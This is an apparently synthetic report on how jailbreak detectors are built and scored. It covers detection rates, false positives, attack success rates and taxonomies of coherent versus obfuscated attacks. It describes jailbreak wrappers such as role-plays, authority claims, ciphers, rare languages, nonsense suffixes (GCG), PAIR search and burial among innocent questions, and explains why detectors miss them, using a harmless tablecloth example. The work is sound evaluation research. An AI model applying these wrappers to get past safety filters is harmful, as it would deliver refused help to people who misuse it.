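# What jailbreak detectors respond to: coherent attacks, obfuscated attacks and the signals behind detection rates

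## What a jailbreak detector decides and how it is scored

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as for instructions on making a weapon or stalking a neighbour. A jailbreak is an input meant to get the refused help anyway. Many jailbreaks are fluent prose, such as a role-play, an invented emergency or a claim to be doing research. Others hide the request in a code, altered spelling, symbols or a picture. Refusal training stops only some jailbreaks, so developers often add a separate classifier that examines the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it labels as an attack or as harmful. Researchers call this classifier a guardrail, a filter, a safeguard or a supervisor, and this report uses "detector" for all of them.

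*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak detectors, states the definition in a form that matters later for the scores. An attacker has a harmful goal G and writes a prompt P. The model returns an answer R, and a judge, typically another model, decides whether R meets G. With a detector in place, the attack succeeds only if the detector allows the exchange and the judge finds that R meets G. If the detector blocks the exchange, the user gets a stock refusal instead of R.

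### Where the detector sits

A detector placed before the model uses only the user's input, and it saves computation because the model never processes a blocked request. A detector can also work while the model is processing the input, using the model's internal state, or after the model has finished, using the answer and usually the request too. A detector placed after the model has to wait for the answer, and Wang and colleagues found that the same detector always added more delay there than before the model.

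But the later position has an advantage, because a detector that sees both the request and the answer can tell when an alarming request has drawn a harmless answer. Wang and colleagues ran WildGuard, an open detector, on 1,000 harmless requests that sound toxic. It flagged more than 10% of them when it saw only the request, and fewer than 5% when it also saw the answer. A detector may also check the whole conversation so far, which is the only way to catch a harmful purpose spread over several innocent-looking messages.

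### Five kinds of detector

The perplexity filter is the simplest detector and measures only how improbable the input text is. It uses a language model to compute the text's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability, as it does with strings unlike ordinary writing. The filter blocks any input whose perplexity exceeds a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues computed perplexity with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and set the limit at the highest perplexity among the plainly worded harmful requests in a public test set, so their filter lets all of those requests through.

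A dedicated attack detector is a small classifier trained on known attacks. The larger of the two versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a typical detector, has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with seven billion for Llama-2-7B. According to Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the detector labels a string of text "benign" or "malicious" based on a score between 0 and 1. It handles up to 512 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan each one, so a long role-play and the request at the end of it can land in different segments.

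Content guards are larger. Each is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to sort text into harm categories. Llama Guard, also from Meta, labels text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, gives the category. WildGuard gives three verdicts at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

A generalist model is an ordinary chatbot model prompted to act as a detector. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 detectors, gave every generalist a one-line instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or not and output 1 or 0. The instruction doesn't list harms or mention jailbreaks. A generalist's score can depend heavily on the instruction as well as the model. On 1,400 plainly worded prompts, a longer, policy-style instruction raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.5%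 to 84.5% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 93.9% to 86.1%. A generalist may also fail to return a usable verdict. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, returned one on 13,960 of 19,049 jailbreak test prompts, and Waibl and colleagues calculated its rates from those prompts alone.

The last kind is a classifier on internal activations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which a separate and usually much smaller classifier can use to classify the input. Some related methods instead use gradients, which measure how the model's output would change if its input or parameters changed slightly. Both approaches require access to the protected model's internals. Wang and colleagues consider this the main limitation, since a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not have that access.

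### Is this an attack, or is this harmful?

These detectors do not all decide the same thing. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* should label a prompt malicious if it explicitly tries to override the instructions that a developer or user has already given, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". This report calls that the attack question. Content guards, and generalists with an instruction like the one above, decide the harm question, which is whether a full answer to the request would do damage. Waibl and colleagues score their jailbreak tests by the harm question, so they label a harmless request inside a jailbreak as benign.

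A jailbreak can be separated into a base request and a wrapper. The base request is what the person wants to know, in plain words. The wrapper is whatever the attacker has put around that request or done to it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which introduces a detector that works on activations, pairs wrappers and base requests freely. In one of its examples, the base request is an innocent question about how to stop other people from pirating one's creative work. The wrapper asks the model to act as a consultant on a film script in which a clever character protects his films and music, and to describe each of the character's steps in detail.

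The request is plainly not harmful, because it asks about copyright. Whether it is an attack depends on how strictly one defines an attack. The film script is a stock jailbreak wrapper, so a detector trained to recognise such wrappers would be correct to flag it. Meta's criterion is narrower and requires an attempt to override instructions, which a film script alone does not make. If the role-play also included a demand that the model drop its earlier instructions, the prompt would be malicious by Meta's criterion too, even though the person still only wants to keep a film from being copied.

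| Input | Is this an attack? | Is this harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-piracy advice, plainly requested | No | No |
| The same request in a role-play that tells the model to drop its instructions | Yes | No |
| A harmful request, plainly put | No | Yes |
| The harmful request in the same role-play | Yes | Yes |

The questions part ways in the two middle rows, and there a detector can be right by its developer's standard and wrong by the tester's. All five dedicated attack detectors that Waibl and colleagues ran on jailbreaks flagged, on average, more than a quarter of the harmless requests in wrappers. By the harm question those are false alarms. By the attack question many of them are correct. (A novelist whose prompt gets blocked will not much care which.)

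Papers distinguish prompt injections from jailbreaks in different ways. *LocalAlign* (2026) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user, who controls the whole user prompt, and a prompt injection as a hostile command in outside material, such as a web page or an email, that the model is processing for somebody else. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes them by purpose, in that an injection hijacks the task, whereas a jailbreak gets the model to produce content that its rules forbid. The two definitions do not always agree. A user who types in a demand to see the developer's hidden instructions is committing an injection by the second definition, yet the card for an earlier detector, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, gives such a demand as its example of a jailbreak.

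The same card's example of an injection is a line asking the model to recommend one product above all others. The line is harmless to read and to answer. It is an attack only because it doesn't belong in the material, so a detector that checks for harm is unlikely to flag it. This probably explains part of why, in Waibl and colleagues' tests, the best generalist caught 69.2% of injections and PIGuard, a dedicated attack detector, caught 92.1%. The researchers note that they had asked the generalists about harm, and that an instruction about injection might narrow the gap.

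### Detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold

The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Some papers report the pass rate, which is the share of attacks that get past the detector. For a detector placed before the model, the pass rate is one minus the detection rate.

Both rates depend on how the detector is set. Most detectors compute a score and flag the input if the score is above a threshold, which is chosen by whoever runs the detector. *CT0* (2026) gives both rates for one classifier at two thresholds, on a public test set called WildJailbreak with 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests, all written in jailbreak style. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier detected 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the benign ones. At 0.2, it detected 95.5% and flagged 16.2%.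 Content guards that output labels can also be adjusted, but less finely. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, has a middle label, "Controversial". In Waibl and colleagues' test of plainly worded requests, its larger version detected 94.9% if that label counted as harmful and 82.3% if it did not.

To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed. On Meta's own private benchmark, the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the second 0.998. With the threshold set so that only 1% of benign inputs triggered an alarm, the first version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second 97.5%.

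Counts make the stakes clearer. Take 1,000 inputs, 50 of them harmful and 950 benign. The numbers are invented.

| Detector | Harmful inputs flagged (of 50) | Benign inputs flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detects 90%, false-positive rate 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| B: detects 90%, false-positive rate 20% | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| C: flags everything | 50 | 950 | 5% |

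A and B have the same detection rate and C has a perfect one, but only A is much use. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because a program that flags nothing classifies 950 of every 1,000 inputs correctly, while B manages only 805.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on the mix of inputs as well as on its detection and false-alarm rates. If harmful inputs are ten times rarer, at 50 in 10,000, detector A still catches 45 of them but raises 199 false alarms, and the share of its flags that are correct falls from 70% to 18%. Test sets often have a higher proportion of harmful inputs. WildJailbreak has almost ten harmful requests for every benign one, so about 98% of the *CT0* classifier's flags were correct at the lower of the two thresholds. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 24% of its flags would be correct in the invented batch of 1,000.

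That last figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, since few everyday requests resemble WildJailbreak's benign ones. A false-positive rate can vary greatly with the benign inputs used to measure it. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, PIGuard flagged 0.3% of the benign inputs in the injection sets and 58.5% of those in the jailbreak sets. They did not test any detector on real traffic, so we can't infer a deployed detector's false-positive rate from their figures.

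### Attack success rate

Papers about jailbreaks more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer from the target model. This rate measures the model and its defences together, so it can be a poor measure of the detector, as Wang and colleagues' results show. They put Llama Guard in front of two open models and sent each the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. Llama Guard let through 56.3% of the prompts both times, because its input was identical. The attack success rate was 6.2% with Llama-3-8B and 19.4% with Vicuna-13B, an older model that refuses less. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 1,000 prompts, yet the attack success rate with Llama-3-8B was still only 7.8%, the same as with no detector.

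A similar confusion can affect pass rates when the detector runs after the model. On those same prompts, with Llama-3-8B as the target, Wang and colleagues report a pass rate of 6.1% for Llama Guard when it runs after the model, a ninth of its rate when it runs before. But for Llama Guard and the two other content guards they tested after the model, the pass rate equals the attack success rate on every attack, so the model's own refusals seem to count as successes for the detector.

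The measured success of an attack also depends on how the answers are judged. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with a stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that this rule counts polite but useless answers as successes. Classifiers that look for harmful content can also misjudge an attack, because an answer can be toxic without giving the attacker what he asked for, or can give it to him in neutral language. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. A high attack success rate in a paper may also come from testing a model without a detector. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested attacks with detectors in place and found that the detectors could catch many of the jailbreaks whose inventors had reported success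 against the model alone.

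## Coherent and obfuscated attacks, told apart

A detection rate for "jailbreaks" averages over texts that may have little in common. Coherent attacks use fluent, meaningful language to disguise the purpose of a request without changing its wording. Obfuscated attacks make the request hard to read.

These definitions are not opposites, because they depend on three properties that can vary separately:

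- Surface: whether the input as a whole looks like ordinary text.
- Readability: whether a reader can understand the request without decoding it.
- Purpose: whether the input openly states what the person is after or hides it behind a pretext.

A coherent attack has an ordinary surface, a readable request and a disguised purpose. An obfuscated attack has an unreadable request, regardless of its surface or purpose. Some attacks meet neither definition, and others combine a fluent pretext with an encoded request.

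### One request in eight wrappers

One harmless base request is "How do I get red wine out of a white tablecloth?" A wrapper changes it the same way it would change a harmful one. Letter substitution turns "wine" into "w1n3". ROT13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turns "red wine" into "erq jvar". The writer could also translate the question into Zulu, add a string of meaningless words after the question mark, or put it between tags as if it were a field in a settings file.

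Other wrappers don't change the letters in the question. In a role-play, the writer asks for a scene in which a butler explains to a new footman, step by step, how he once saved the tablecloth. In an authority claim, the writer has spilled her drink but says she is a museum conservator who needs the method for the museum's records. She can also bury the question by putting it fifth in a list of eight, between one about sock drawers and one about tomatoes.

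| Wrapper | Ordinary surface? | Readable request? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Stated |
| Letter substitution | No | With some effort | Stated |
| Encoding | No | No | Stated, once decoded |
| Rare language | Yes, to a speaker | Only to a speaker | Stated |
| Appended nonsense | No | Yes | Stated |
| Structured markup | No | Yes | Stated |
| Role-play | Yes | Yes | Disguised |
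| Authority claim | Yes | Yes | Disguised, if the claim supplies a reason |
| Burial among innocent questions | Yes | Yes | Stated |

Appended nonsense changes only the surface, and role-play changes only the purpose. Burial changes none of the plain request's three entries. The request is still there in plain words, so if burial works, it works because of the harmless text around the request. A buried request is fluent throughout but disguises nothing, so it isn't a coherent attack as defined above. Waibl and colleagues put burial in its own category, "semantic and structural manipulation", with two versions that place the harmful request either in the middle or at the end of a list of innocent questions and answers.

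### Readable to whom?

*JailBound* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark, defines obfuscation as hiding a prompt's meaning to get past keyword-based filters while keeping it readable to the model. An obfuscated attack therefore needs the target model to recover a request that the detector can't. If the model can't recover it either, the prompt is just noise. The encoding also achieves little against a detector that judges meaning and can recover the request.

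The target model may well be what fails to interpret an altered prompt. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in plain form and in jailbreak form. The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The possible causes Maple and colleagues list include failure to interpret the altered prompts, real robustness, errors in judging the answers, and refusals prompted by the look of the jailbreak. They leave the question open.

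Rare languages are the hardest case for the definition of obfuscation. The tablecloth question in Zulu is ordinary prose to anyone who speaks Zulu, and it states its purpose outright, but a detector trained mostly on English may get almost nothing from it. Whether the attack is obfuscated therefore depends on how well the detector handles Zulu. The attack works because models are less capable in rare languages, which also makes test prompts harder to produce. Waibl and colleagues expected some failures when they had a language model translate 720 base requests into rare languages, and 74 of the translations still failed their quality check after five attempts.

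ASCII art, which draws letters with rows of punctuation marks, is unusual in being easier for people to read than for language models. A person sees the letters at a glance, while a model receives long runs of dashes and slashes. How legible a text is to people is therefore a poor guide to what a detector can use.

### Nonsense, tags and automated search

Some attacks add a meaningless string to a readable request. GCG, the best-known method, finds the string by automated optimisation against a model. The string doesn't make the request any harder to read. By the definitions above, these attacks are neither obfuscated nor coherent, though Waibl and colleagues class them as obfuscation. A detector that misses one has missed a plainly worded harmful request followed by meaningless text.

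*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, defines a "semantic" jailbreak as a fluent prompt, with perplexity in the range of ordinary text, that contains no short stretch whose removal would make the attack fail. A request with a nonsense suffix clearly fails the second condition and usually the first. But the definition also excludes coherent prompts that depend on a short pretext. For example, deleting the museum conservator's one-sentence claim leaves only the plain question about wine.

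A persona written as markup is hard to classify for a different reason. Suppose the butler's scene arrives as a settings file, with one tagged field for his name, another for his duties and a third for the question. The format is odd and the purpose is disguised, but the request is readable. Waibl and colleagues would count it as "structural obfuscation", which covers any request buried in a structured format. Maple and colleagues report "wrappers and schemas" separately from "role-play and template jailbreaks", and the butler's file could belong to both. "Obfuscated" seems the wrong word, since nobody has to decode anything. If a detector flags the file, we can't tell from the verdict alone whether it responded to the tags or the butler.

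Automated search causes the most disagreement. In PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak, tries it on the target and rewrites it based on the reply. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, describes the results as semantic, prompt-level jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints that work, shows a PAIR prompt next to a GCG one and calls only the GCG one token-level, meaning it works on individual word fragments. It also describes PAIR's prompts as interpretable to humans.

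Pratap and colleagues nevertheless group PAIR with GCG as token-level attacks. They say both use a compact stretch of adversarial text, usually a suffix, with unusual statistics. This description fits GCG but fits PAIR badly, and the only perplexity figure they cite to support it is for GCG strings. A PAIR prompt that reads like a writer's request for help with a novel is a coherent attack, no matter how many drafts a machine wrote to produce it.

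The confusion comes from classifying a text by its origin. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reimplements published attacks so that researchers can compare them, avoids this by giving every attack two labels. "Search" describes how the attacker finds the prompt, from a single attempt to repeated trials against the target. "Carrier" describes how the prompt packages the request, for instance by rephrasing it, writing it as code or an equation, or encoding it. Only the carrier is visible to a detector placed before the model, so only the carrier can directly affect the detector's response. A search could still leave statistical traces, but these would be part of the text and could be measured there.

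### Four ways of sorting the same attacks

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) divides the attacks in BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, into syntactic, narrative and generative families. Syntactic attacks change the characters, for example by encoding or reversing the text. Narrative attacks put the request into a ready-made template, often a story. The generative family consists only of PAIR, which in the paper's example turned a harmful request into a request for help with a novel. The narrative and generative families therefore both contain fluent pretexts, and they differ in whether a template or an attacking model produced the text.

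Waibl and colleagues dropped the generative family for BELLS-O, reasoning that prompts found by search are tied to the model the attacker searched against, whereas a detector should block anything dangerous whether or not it works on a given model. They kept only standard patterns from those attacks, such as the nonsense suffix. They grouped their 13 techniques by how they generated the prompts and what that required: six kinds of language and symbol obfuscation, five of psychological framing, and two of semantic and structural manipulation. Short programs did most of the obfuscation, a language model wrote the scenarios for the psychological attacks, and the manipulation attacks needed a stock of innocent filler questions. This grouping is a sensible way to organise work on a dataset, but attacks in the same category may not look alike to a detector.

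*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into seven families by the means they use to get past a model's safeguards: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning (which here means planting false or escalating material in the conversation). Obfuscation is a very broad family that includes misspellings, encodings, rare languages, trigger phrases, requests inside code comments, and even ordinary paraphrase. "By what means may one banish claret from white linen?" would count as obfuscation if it were an attack, although the sentence is readable and its purpose is clear. Writing a request in capital letters changes only its surface, but it counts as privilege escalation because it imitates a command.

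*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to distinguishing coherent from obfuscated attacks. It describes some attacks as relying on visible structural manipulation and others as staying largely coherent on the surface while changing how the model interprets the request. But it reports results by three families that do not follow this distinction: manual or discourse-driven attacks, attacks found by optimisation or search, and automated or structure-heavy attacks. The last family includes PAIR, along with ciphers and requests spread over lines of code.

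| Attack | Mariaccia and colleagues | Waibl and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten role-play | Narrative | Psychological framing | Impersonation and fiction | Manual or discourse-driven |
| Encoding or cipher | Syntactic | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | Automated or structure-heavy |
| Rare language | Not listed | Obfuscation | Obfuscation, as a separate case | Not listed |
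| Nonsense suffix | Not listed | Obfuscation | Obfuscation, but "automatic" in their data | Optimisation or search |
| Fluent prompt from PAIR | Generative | Excluded | Outside the seven families | Automated or structure-heavy |
| Burial among innocent questions | Not listed | Manipulation | Cognitive overload | Not listed |

The four agree about handwritten role-play except for what to call it, and they all class encoding as a change of form. Almost all their disagreement is about attacks that fall between these two.

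Taxonomies also differ in how they classify attacks that combine techniques. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which sorts attacks by the training weakness they exploit, and *JailBound* both have a separate class for mixed attacks. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) instead allows several labels for one input, and separates changes of spelling ("orthographic" techniques) from changes of situation ("pragmatic" techniques). An encoded request inside a role-play would therefore get both labels, whereas a taxonomy with a mixed class would count it only as mixed.

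### What the sorting does to an average

The mix of attacks in a test set can have a large effect on published detection rates. Waibl and colleagues built their own jailbreak set by putting every base request through all six obfuscation techniques and both manipulation techniques, but only one of the five psychological techniques, because those are expensive to generate. As a result, about 66% of the 6,406 prompts are in the obfuscation category and only 11% are in the psychological one. An overall detection rate on this set therefore mostly reflects how well a detector catches what they call obfuscation.

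About a third of the prompts in the obfuscated category (1,440 of 4,246) leave the request in readable words and only add nonsense suffixes or structured markup. If a detector catches these easily but fails on ciphers, its average detection rate for the category won't reflect how well it does on either type.

The other large set in their tests is even harder to divide into coherent and obfuscated attacks. BET, a tool that builds attacks by layering small modifications, has 73 modifications to a request's framing and 75 to its articulation. The framing group includes encodings as well as fictional worlds and psychological priming. BET applies modifications singly, in pairs and in random combinations, so many of its prompts probably contain both a pretext and an encoding. Calculating separate detection rates for the two kinds of attack would require going back to the individual modifications.

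Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian-English model, then labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations, often with more than one technique. The counts in their table of technique families total 2,457, so the average conversation appears almost twice and the family rates are not independent. Obfuscation had the lowest attack success rate of the seven families, at 13 of 139 conversations, or 9.4%. But when an attack relied mainly on a ready-made trigger string found by optimisation, they labelled it "automatic" and left it out of the seven families. Those attacks succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations. If we counted them as obfuscation, as Waibl and colleagues count nonsense suffixes, the family's rate would rise to 13.2%, moving it from last place to about level with cognitive overload.

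Separating coherent attacks from obfuscated ones can reverse a conclusion drawn from Yin and colleagues' results. Their defence has two branches. The structural branch reduces a prompt to an outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and blocks the original if the rebuilt version is missing important content. The semantic branch judges directly whether the original prompt is unsafe. They tested each branch separately, in front of the same open model, on PAIR prompts and CodeAttack, the two sets of attacks in their structure-heavy family. CodeAttack consists mainly of requests in ciphers and code-like structures.

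| Attack success rate | Structural branch alone | Semantic branch alone |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34.2% | 4.9% |
| CodeAttack | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| Average for the family | 17.3% | 6.8% |

The semantic branch's average lead of more than ten points on structure-heavy attacks depends on counting PAIR as one of them. On CodeAttack, the attack in that family with heavy structure, the structural branch leads by eight points. Yin and colleagues notice the contrast and suggest that PAIR prompts tend to keep a fluent surface, which gives the structural branch less to detect. That fluency would place PAIR in the discourse-driven family. Moving it there would leave CodeAttack as the only structure-heavy attack, so the family average would favour the structural branch even though the underlying measurements were the same.

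## What a difference in detection rates can show

Even when researchers sort attacks properly, a detection rate doesn't reveal why a detector flagged anything. Suppose a detector flags 90% of coherent attacks and 30% of obfuscated ones. It is tempting to conclude that it relies on the meaning of the request, which a role-play leaves readable and a cipher hides. That conclusion needs three premises:

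1. The gap is real, so the detector would also flag coherent attacks more often in a fresh sample.
2. The request is readable in the coherent attacks and unreadable in the obfuscated ones.
3. Nothing else that affects the verdict differs between the two sets in a way that could produce the gap.

The gap may not be real if the test set is small or repetitive. The obfuscated attacks may also include readable requests, like the one-third of BELLS-O's obfuscated prompts that only add a nonsense suffix or markup. The hardest premise to satisfy is that nothing else differs between the two kinds of attack, because a cipher hides the words of a request along with its meaning. A filter that just looks for the word "wine" would catch the tablecloth question in a role-play and miss it in ROT13, so it would show the same gap without understanding the question. Coherent attacks also tend to contain stock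 phrases, which a detector may have learned from its training data.

The absence of a gap is no more conclusive. A detector that can decode the ciphers could respond to meaning in both sets.

### Three detectors with the same gap

Three hypothetical detectors each respond to one signal. The word matcher flags inputs that contain alarming words, such as "steal". The form matcher flags common features of jailbreaks, such as a persona set-up, regardless of the request inside. The meaning detector flags requests that would be harmful to answer. The table gives invented results for 100 inputs of each kind, with a role-play as the wrapper.

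| Inputs flagged (of 100, invented) | Harmful, plain | Harmful, wrapped | Benign, plain | Benign, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 90 | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| Form matcher | 2 | 90 | 2 | 90 |
| Meaning detector | 90 | 90 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each detector also flags 30 of 100 harmful requests in ciphers. One detector flags alarming words that the weaker ciphers leave intact, the form matcher recognises a few ciphers from its training, and the meaning detector can decode a few. All three detect 90% of coherent attacks and 30% of obfuscated ones, with a false-positive rate of 2% on ordinary requests. A benchmark that reported only those figures would rank them equal. It would be a mistake to infer from the gap between the two detection rates that a detector relies on meaning, because only one of the three does.

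Detection rates on plain harmful requests would be enough to identify the form matcher, which catches only 2% of them. They would not distinguish the word matcher from the meaning detector, because those two have the same result in every column.

A low detection rate on plain requests can also be mistaken for a sign of memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026), which introduces its own detector, also tests an injection detector from the company ProtectAI. The ProtectAI detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.) *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation, but JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, so a form matcher would miss nearly all the harmful ones without having memorised anything. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) likewise found that ProtectAI's detector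 caught 0% of plain harmful requests. New attacks in familiar wrappers would be a better test, because a form matcher should catch them and a detector that had only memorised old prompts should miss them.

### What each control adds

Three controls would separate the imaginary detectors. The results are again invented.

| Inputs flagged (of 100, invented) | Benign request, same wrapper | Benign request, alarming words | Harmful request, reworded without alarming words |
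|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 2 | 90 | 2 |
| Form matcher | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| Meaning detector | 2 | 2 | 90 |

Putting benign requests in the same wrappers shows how much the wrapper contributes to a detector's verdict. The wrappers must be identical, since a detector might flag a crude role-play and pass a subtle one. The wrapper may also contain alarming words. If the role-play is about a jewel thief, the word matcher will flag it too, and its result will look like the form matcher's. A high flag rate on these benign requests shows that the detector responds to something in the wrapper, which is not necessarily a fault.

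Benign requests that contain alarming words can test whether a detector is matching words. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls these requests pseudo-malicious prompts and gives two examples. The first, "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", is harmless on any reading, so a detector that flags it has probably responded to the word "criminal". In the second, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A detector could interpret this question correctly and still flag it, because the answer would also help a shoplifter. Flags on such borderline requests may reflect a strict policy and be weak evidence of word matching.

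The third control uses versions of one base request that differ in a single respect. Any change in the verdict must then come from that difference, or from chance if the detector's output varies between runs. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six content guards this way, but with chatbot answers instead of attack prompts. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", a score of 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to count as safe. The word "unsafe" probably caused the lower score.

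When a guard had confidently labelled the original answer unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. For answers confidently labelled safe, the figure was below 1% for every guard. The high rates are probably based on few answers, because some are round values such as 50%, 60% and 75%. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some may differ in meaning from the original answers.

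Unstable verdicts are better evidence of what a guard responds to than stable ones, because a guard that labels everything safe never reverses its verdict. One training method that Pinneri and Louizos tried reduced reversals, apparently by raising all safety scores, but accuracy fell.

### How the test prompts can create a gap

Some attacks, including those from GCG and PAIR, are in a test set because they worked on a particular model. Waibl and colleagues argue that when researchers reuse such prompts to score a detector, the score reflects the target model as much as the detector.

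Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 drafts, of which a detector would flag 900. The target model refuses 800, all of which the detector would also flag, because the model and the detector respond to much the same things. The attacker keeps the other 200. The detector flags 100 of these, so its measured detection rate is 50%, even though it would flag 90% of everything the attacker wrote. If PAIR generates the coherent attacks and a short program generates the ciphers, only the coherent attacks go through this selection, so the detector will seem worse at detecting them than it is.

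Selection may also have affected a study that infers word matching from refusal rates. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models with extra training against prompt injection, rather than separate detectors. Their test set had 289 difficult attacks and 61 benign technical documents. An ordinary Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the benign documents. A version with the StruQ defence refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the benign documents. Li and Zhao infer that the training taught the model to respond to trigger words, which the attacks avoid and the documents contain.

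The results look like those of a word matcher. But the framework used to build the prompt set includes attacks that the ordinary model refuses and the defended model carries out. If the prompts were chosen by that rule, part of the fall in detection comes from how they were selected. The training may also have damaged the model more generally, since the StruQ version produced malformed output at the first step of 69.1% of ordinary agent tasks.

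Overlap between test prompts and training data can also produce a gap. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that the guard's training data may have included the public prompts. That's possible, but the new prompts also differed in other ways. Many presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, and 135 of the 145 were harmful, whereas the public prompts included hundreds of benign conversations. A guard that misses many attacks but rarely flags benign text would lose accuracy from the higher share of harmful prompts alone.

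Measuring the overlap between training and test data directly is more informative. Overlap doesn't always inflate a score by much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a content guard, reports that 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test set overlapped with the guard's training data. For the other test sets, removing overlapping prompts changed F1 by at most 0.017. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) also reports only a modest drop for its detector on WildJailbreak prompts that shared few word sequences with the training data and used different attack strategies.

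But a detector can benefit from familiar data without having seen the test prompts. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so in those datasets any feature that identifies the source also predicts the label. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn and tested the classifier on it. A detector trained on many role-plays and few ciphers could have a similar advantage on role-plays. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) adds that detectors working on internal states may depend on the reference and calibration data used to set their scores and thresholds.

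Synthetic prompts can also carry traces of the model that wrote them. In the first run of BELLS-O, ministral-3b-2512, a small model from Mistral, detected about 97% of harmful prompts and ranked first by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious of this result because an uncensored version of another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. They had a model from outside the test paraphrase the 380 harmful ones. The small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other detectors' rates didn't change materially. In a set of 1,100 harmful prompts, a three-point fall means about 33 more misses, or roughly 9% of the paraphrased prompts.

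If paraphrasing had only made the prompts harder, other detectors should have done worse too. A trace is therefore the most likely explanation, though Waibl and colleagues did not test for one independently, and the comparison comes from a single early run. In the final data, synthetic prompts were still slightly easier for 20 of 24 detectors, by a median of 2.8 points across all 24, but Mistral's models had no special advantage. Traces could affect the comparison between coherent and obfuscated attacks because a language model usually writes the role-plays, while a short program produces the ciphers. A cipher would also scramble any trace in the base request.

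A large number of prompts may contain little independent evidence. The BET set has 8,233 harmful prompts, but they are built from only ten base requests. If a detector doesn't recognise the harm in one of the ten, it may miss hundreds of prompts. GPT-5.2 detected 94.8% of the set, and Waibl and colleagues give a 95% interval that allows for this repetition, from 90.1% to 99.6%. Treating the prompts as independent would narrow the interval to about half a point on either side.

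The usual formula multiplies the variance of a rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per base request and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on prompts with the same base request. BET has about 823 prompts per request, so a correlation of 0.12 makes the confidence interval ten times wider. Adding base requests would narrow the interval, but adding more wrappers would barely change it.

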